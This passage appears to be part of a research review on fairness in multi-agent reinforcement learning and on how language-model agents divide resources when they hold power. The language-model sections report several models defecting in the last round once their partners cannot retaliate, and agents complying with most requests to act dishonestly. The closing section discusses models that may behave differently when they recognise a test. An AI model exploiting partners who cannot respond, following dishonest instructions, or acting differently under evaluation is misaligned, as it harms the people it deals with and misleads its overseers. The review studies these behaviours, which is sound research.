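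*Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained agents in groups of three to travel to a set of goals, then tested them in groups of three, five, seven and ten. Some agents trained with a min–max fair assignment of goals, which keeps the largest burden on any one agent low, and some of these also had a fairness reward. At moderate congestion, agents trained with fair assignments remained fairer than agents trained with random ones. This is encouraging evidence that fair behaviour can carry over to larger groups, but the experiment did not test whether it lasts when one agent gains power over the others.

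New environments and new partners can cause separate problems. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents in a cooperative foraging game. Agents trained by ordinary self-play failed when the goals moved to new locations. Self-play in varied environments solved that problem, but the agents still did worse with new partners because they had developed conventions with copies of themselves. When both the locations and the partners were new, they performed about half as well as an agent trained with a varied population of such partners. These results concern coordination, but a convention for dividing rewards could depend on familiar partners in the same way.

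### Training with random and uncertain preferences

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) tried to train agents that cooperate without letting defectors exploit them. At the start of each training game, the program randomly divides the agents into groups. Random weights determine how much each agent values its own reward and those of others in its group, so an agent alone in its group is selfish.

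Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and how noisy it is. It often can't tell whether another agent is a friend, so it has to judge by behaviour. For the test, Baker removed both the shared rewards and the noise, so the agents were playing the original selfish game and could observe that they were.

One test used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 2. If an agent puts a third of its weight on its partner's reward, defecting against a cooperator is worth

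$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2) = 2$$

which is the same as cooperating. With more weight on its partner, it gains by cooperating in any single round, and with less, it gains by defecting. With two agents and Baker's random weights, about three agents in eight fall into the cooperative group, so both kinds of partner are common in training.

In the test, agents with ordinary selfish training always defected. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty about how rewards were shared made this behaviour more stable. When the agents trained in teams that shared rewards almost equally, and knew this for certain, they never learned to reciprocate.

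The agents also learned to use reputation. In a three-player version, one agent watched the others and then played a single round against a partner it had never faced. It usually defected against a partner that had always defected and cooperated with one that had always cooperated. Agents trained without uncertainty didn't learn this.

Baker's results show that cooperation can survive when agents can observe that they no longer share rewards. But training could also produce this selfish game, so it wasn't entirely new to them. Their partners could also retaliate in most rounds, so avoiding retaliation explains the cooperation better than a preference for equality does.

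Baker's physics-based survival game, Oasis, shows that successful cooperation can exclude an agent. Three agents compete for food that can support only two, and they can attack each other. Selfish agents died often, with deaths spread fairly evenly among them. Baker's agents survived longer on average, but in some training conditions a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths because the other two formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food. With too little food for all three, equality would have required the agents to take turns. The game had no permanently stronger role, and the excluded agent was weak only because the others had combined against it.

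Baker also reports informally that, in most environments, agents generally did better when their input indicated that they were uncertain about their relationships, even though the environment had no added noise or shared rewards. The game and the trained network were the same in both cases, so the information alone changed how the agents behaved. A frozen policy that can observe its position might similarly respond to the information that its strong role is permanent, but Baker's finding doesn't show whether it would become more or less fair.

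### Policies that are symmetric by construction

Instead of rewarding fairness, a designer can restrict which policies the agents are able to learn. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, gave every agent in a team the same policy network with the same weights. If two agents swap places, their actions then swap too. Mathematicians call this property equivariance:

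$$\pi(\sigma \cdot \text{state}) = \sigma \cdot \pi(\text{state})$$

Here π is the team's joint policy, and σ rearranges the agents.

Grupen and colleagues define a team as fair if an agent's reward is statistically independent of its identity. They prove that symmetric policies meet this standard if the agents have identical abilities and are equally likely to start in each position.

The test used three pursuers that chase one evader. All three receive the reward whichever of them makes a capture, so fairness here concerns who makes the captures. Without the symmetry requirement, two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. With it, the pursuers shared the captures evenly.

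Grupen and colleagues also varied the pursuers' skill by lowering their speed from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's over 125,000 training episodes. The symmetric team's success rate dropped steeply below 0.9, much faster than the unrestricted team's. Slow pursuers need to take on different jobs, and a shared policy makes that difficult.

A softer version lets each agent keep its own network but penalises it for heading in a different direction than its teammates would in the same state. With this version, fairness reduced the team's performance little or not at all down to a speed of 0.8, but reduced it more and more at lower speeds. When the penalty was too large, the team did even worse than the one with identical networks. Fairness scores can also be misleading at very low speeds, because a team that never catches the evader has perfectly equal results.

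All three pursuers always had the same speed, so the experiment shows how the whole team's skill affects how much performance it loses by being fair. Neither the experiment nor the proof covers a team in which one pursuer is faster than the others.

Symmetry also doesn't restrain an agent in a stronger position. Two agents that share a policy of keeping all 10 as dictator count as a fair team when a coin flip assigns the roles, because an agent's identity doesn't predict its reward. If one of them is always the dictator, the policy is still symmetric, but the proof no longer applies because the agents aren't equally likely to start in each role.

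## What do language-model agents do when they know they have the upper hand?

Language models often share equally even when the prompt makes clear that the other player can't refuse. But many give less if they reason before answering or if the prompt calls them selfish, and some stop cooperating as soon as their partner can no longer retaliate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were prompted to play the games but not trained on them. Researchers have also trained language models in games, sometimes in every role, but that work has focused on new tasks and partners rather than on what a model does after it gains power.

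Language models allow a more direct test than the agents described so far. A network that plays grid games can respond to its power over a partner only if its inputs happen to reveal that power. A language model reads the rules in words, so a researcher can tell it that its partner has no veto and change nothing else.

### One model in both roles

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by role-symmetric self-play. As in *Breaking the Impasse*, one model plays both sides and the system prompt specifies its role. The games are tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a simple negotiation game. The reward at the end of each game is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

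The program also keeps a separate baseline for each role. This is a running average, b, of what the role earns in each game:

$$b \leftarrow d\,b + (1-d)\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

R is the reward, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. A determines whether training makes the model's moves more or less likely. Suppose the first player has an advantage and earns 0.4 on average, while the second earns −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so the model gets less credit for winning from the better position. Without a separate average for each player, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

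The baselines don't make the model any fairer, because in principle subtracting the same number from every result in a role doesn't change which behaviour earns most there.

Liu and colleagues trained language models on three zero-sum games to improve their reasoning. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight reasoning benchmarks. The players swapped roles during training, but each could gain only at the other's expense. The benchmarks don't measure how the model would treat a weaker partner.

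### Fine-tuning for cooperation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently pushed language models from several families towards greedy behaviour in social dilemmas. Training with an adapted version of the Advantage Alignment algorithm instead produced agents that cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and resisted even agents trained specifically to exploit them.

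The paper attributes this result to the algorithm rather than to role-swapping, and it compares partners by their greed rather than their power. Reciprocity is a good defence against a greedy partner but gives an agent no reason to be generous to a partner that can't respond.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) rewarded moral behaviour directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma2-2b-it, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and gave the actions neutral names so that it couldn't just recall the standard answers. One reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and another was the two players' combined payoff. Some of the strategies carried over to other simple games the model hadn't trained on. The training game was symmetric, so it had no distinct roles to swap, and both players always had a move.

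*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example answers instead of using rewards. The answers were derived either from pure self-interest or from Alger and Weibull's *Homo moralis*, whose utility gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The examples came from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice and can exploit a partner that has already cooperated. This brief advantage was part of the training game rather than something the model gained afterwards.

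*MoralReason* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on written moral dilemmas raised a model's score for deontological (duty-based) reasoning on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450, to 0.657. Similar training for virtue ethics was much less successful. The model judged the dilemmas on its own, with no game roles to swap and no partner to have power over.

We can work out what some of these training signals would favour if the model became a dictator with a fixed sum to divide.

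| What training favours | What it implies for a dictator |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity that serves the agent's own payoff | Keep everything, because the recipient can't reciprocate |
| No defection against a cooperator | No guidance, because the recipient hasn't made a move |
| The highest combined payoff | Any split, because the total is the same |
| *Homo moralis* with κ below 1 and linear utility | Keep everything |

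None of them requires an equal split. A language model might still generalise beyond what its reward specifies, for example from "don't defect" to "treat others well", and so share when it plays the dictator. The transfer that Tennant and colleagues found makes such generalisation plausible.

### Generous dictators

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide a sum with another participant, who had no say. They wrote the request in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times, so each setting has up to 100 results per model. Most models usually gave half. People give about 28% on average, according to a review the paper cites.

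When the models didn't split equally, they tended to give away more than half. Qwen was the exception, and kept the larger share more often than the others did. DeepSeek's and Claude's choices hardly varied, but Gemini's changed sharply with small changes in wording. For example, Gemini was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

Longer system prompts also affected the models' behavior. DeepSeek's system prompt for its own product made several other companies' models more generous, while short prompts such as "You are an assistant" usually had little effect. Companies that deploy a model write its system prompt, so they may be able to change how the model uses its power without retraining it.

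The prompt can also make a model more selfish. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the Q-learning experiments) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the role of dictator. It gave 46.4% on average under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish". The team calculated these averages from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, rather than from a sample of replies.

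A single word in the instruction halved the gift, although even the "selfish" dictator gave away more than a fifth. An owner who wants a tough negotiator could easily write a stronger instruction.

### Reasoning makes dictators less generous

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that reason at length before answering to models that don't. Each model played each game 100 times. In all four model families, the reasoning version gave less as the dictator in the dictator game.

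| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Gift without reasoning | Gift with reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 21.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% | 8.9 |

The averages don't show how each model's giving varied between trials. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16% of them. If o1 gave exactly half in all the others, its average would be 42.0% with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, which match the figures Li and Shirado report. So o1 seems to have either shared equally or kept everything. DeepSeek-R1 was much more consistent, with gifts close to 28% and a standard deviation of only 4.2 points.

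In the same study, GPT-4o played a public goods game, in which four players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it worked through 15 reasoning steps. This experiment may exaggerate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The models in the table received no such steps, so their lower gifts are better evidence of that effect.

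Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model selfish. Zhang and colleagues found features (patterns of internal activity) in Llama that differed between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts. They then ran the "generous" prompt with some features' values replaced by those from the "selfish" prompt. This reduced giving by 10.3 points for the features most associated with multi-step reasoning tasks, compared with 1.0 point for features associated with quick judgements.

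Most features that promote words such as "equal" and "split" were in the reasoning group, but so were many features that promote self-interest. Reasoning may therefore draw on either kind, and the result could depend on how a company trained the model to reason.

The eight models in the table are older or smaller ones, all from early 2025 or before, so these results don't establish how much the newest reasoning models would give.

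### How much depends on the power to refuse?

The drop from a model's ultimatum offer to its dictator gift measures how much of its fairness depends on the other player's power to refuse. Humans offer an average of about 40% of the total in the ultimatum game and give about 28% in the dictator game, so the average is 12 points, or about 30%, lower when the other player can't refuse. These averages come from different groups of people, but they provide a useful benchmark.

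Researchers have come close to comparing what language models offer in the ultimatum game with what they give in the dictator game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran both games with 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less, but the paper doesn't print the dictator gifts. Zhang and colleagues also used both games, but they show Llama's ultimatum offers only in a graph. The models in Li and Shirado's study played the ultimatum game only as responders, so they made no offers.

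A model's dictator gift limits how much its giving could drop from the ultimatum game to the dictator game. If the model never offers more than half in the ultimatum game, the drop can't exceed 50% minus its dictator gift.

| Dictator | Gift | Largest possible drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neutral prompt | 46.4% | 3.6 |
| o1 | 42.0% | 8.0 |
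| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1% | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 22.4 |

GPT-4o splits equally even when the other player has no veto, so its equal splits can hardly depend on one. A veto might affect the last three models' offers as much as it affects people's, or more. It might also have no effect, if these models make similarly low offers in the ultimatum game.

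Their behaviour as responders supports this reading of GPT-4o. The lowest share it would accept averaged 10%, a fifth of what it gave as a dictator, so it could offer a copy of itself much less than half with little risk of rejection. DeepSeek-R1's minimum averaged about 22%, much closer to the 28% it gave.

An ultimatum offer alone doesn't show a preference for equality. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the guilt weight β from average ultimatum offers. But a purely selfish model that correctly predicts refusals also makes generous offers, so this method could give it a positive β.

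Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of generosity share a cause. Zhang and colleagues combined the features from the dictator game into a "steering vector" and added it to Llama's internal activity while it answered. Steering towards the "generous" pattern raised its offers in the ultimatum game as well, and steering the other way lowered them. Steering changed almost nothing in three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model write larger numbers. This suggests that Llama's ultimatum offers depend partly on something other than the risk of refusal, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

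### When the partner can no longer retaliate

Affonso's experiments with repeated games remove leverage in another way. The models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, and the prompt stated the current round number and the total. A player that defects in round 10 faces no retaliation. This is true of both players, so neither has more power than the other, but comparing round 10 with earlier rounds shows whether a model cooperates only while its partner can respond.

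| Model | Games | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 30.4% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 look almost equally cooperative in round 9 but diverge completely in round 10, the last round. Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" until round 9, then switched to words like "defect" in round 10. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.

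Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have considered what the last round allows.

A third explanation is that Opus 4.6 kept copying its partner. Its opponents were fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. If 59% of its partners cooperated in round 9, these rates would produce 57% cooperation in round 10. That share is plausible, since partners cooperated in 72% of the first nine rounds.

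If Opus 4.6 copied its partner's moves to the end of the game, a partner that had cooperated would be safe. But copying isn't the same as kindness to the powerless, because the recipient in a dictator game makes no move for the model to copy.

Models from the same company can also behave differently. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in the last round, while its successor's didn't change. Across all rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, and the larger GPT-5.4 48.4%. The results for the largest models come from one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even so, a company can't assume that an upgraded model will behave like the one it tested.

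### Stronger and weaker models

A model can also have the upper hand because it is better at the game. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each mix. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it gave less while benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions.

GPT-4o contributed less over time, and cooperation in groups with two models of each kind fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Groups made up entirely of o1 averaged 740 points, while all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932. The reasoning model had an advantage over its partners, but they could still withdraw, and everyone earned fewer points.

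Affonso found less exploitation in the bargaining games than the differences in cooperation might suggest. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another in a game where each player demands a share of 100 tokens and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, regardless of how often a model cooperated in other games. Even a selfish model has a good reason to be moderate, since demanding too much risks getting nothing, so we can't tell from these demands how much it would take from a partner who couldn't make the deal fail.

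Neither study gives one model lasting authority over another, such as the right to assign its work or cut its pay. The closest game is third-party punishment, in which a model watches one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the offender. In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o punished the offender in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. The models mostly used their power over another player's payoff to defend a norm, but punishing always cost them something, so the game doesn't test whether they would use authority for profit.

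When a language-model agent has the upper hand, its owner's instructions may matter more than its own tendencies. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which language-model agents complied with 79–98% of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42% for people.

### Do models already know the answer?

Language models' training text includes descriptions of the ultimatum game, results of experiments with people, and arguments about which offers are fair. A model playing the game might therefore repeat a familiar answer that has little to do with how it would divide resources in other situations.

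In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game when the prompt gave them sadness or disgust, as people do in published experiments. The paper suggests that these well-known effects may be in the training data. DeepSeek-R1's gifts in the dictator game may be another example. They averaged 27.6%, close to the published human average of 28%. This may be a coincidence, but a model that had memorised the human result could produce the same number.

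Researchers try to avoid memorised answers by disguising the game. Affonso labelled the options with random letters, such as J and F, and described the payoffs in words. Tennant and colleagues also used neutral names. Neutral labels stop a model from reacting to the word "cooperate", but a capable model may still recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues used versions of the dictator game in which each unit the dictator gives up is worth either 4 units or a quarter of a unit to the recipient. Under these payoffs, three simple rules for dividing 100 units lead to very different gifts.

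| Each unit given is worth | Gift for equal payoffs | Gift for the largest total | Gift from a habit of giving half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to the recipient | 50 | Any amount | 50 |
| 4 to the recipient | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| ¼ to the recipient | 80 | 0 | 50 |

In the standard game, a preference for equal payoffs and a learned habit of answering "half" lead to the same answer. In the games in the other two rows, they lead to different answers. Zhang and colleagues used these games to check that steering still had an effect, and it did, in the expected direction. The same design could test for memorised answers in any model.

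The differences between models are also hard to explain by memory alone. Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, although the models were probably trained on many of the same textbooks, which contain both the selfish answer and the fair one. Familiarity with the game might explain why a model can produce either answer, but something else, probably later training, has to determine which one it gives.

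### Do models know that it's a test?

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is easy to do in most of these experiments. Affonso's prompts tell the model that it is playing a game with another player, and the tokens have no value outside the game. Generosity therefore costs the model's owner nothing, whereas in a real negotiation it could cost the owner money.

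Many models don't behave well in these tests. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time, and Gemini 3 Pro exploited its partners in the last round even though its reasoning was visible. If these models recognised the test, they didn't respond by trying to appear kind. But recognition could also make a model more selfish, if it treats the exercise as a strategy problem with a correct solution. Recognising the test could therefore bias the results in either direction, and the bias may differ between models.

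Einwiller and colleagues' ten phrasings show whether a result depends on particular words, but all ten are still recognisable as requests to divide money with a stranger. Cover stories would be more useful because they could place the same choice inside an ordinary task, such as dividing a bonus between two contractors. Affonso planned to use cover stories but didn't run them at scale.

Researchers could also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a published experiment. The features that Zhang and colleagues found affect behavior in several games, so researchers could check whether those features are active when a model divides resources in a realistic task. If they were active only in games that resemble published experiments, generosity in those games would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in realistic tasks.
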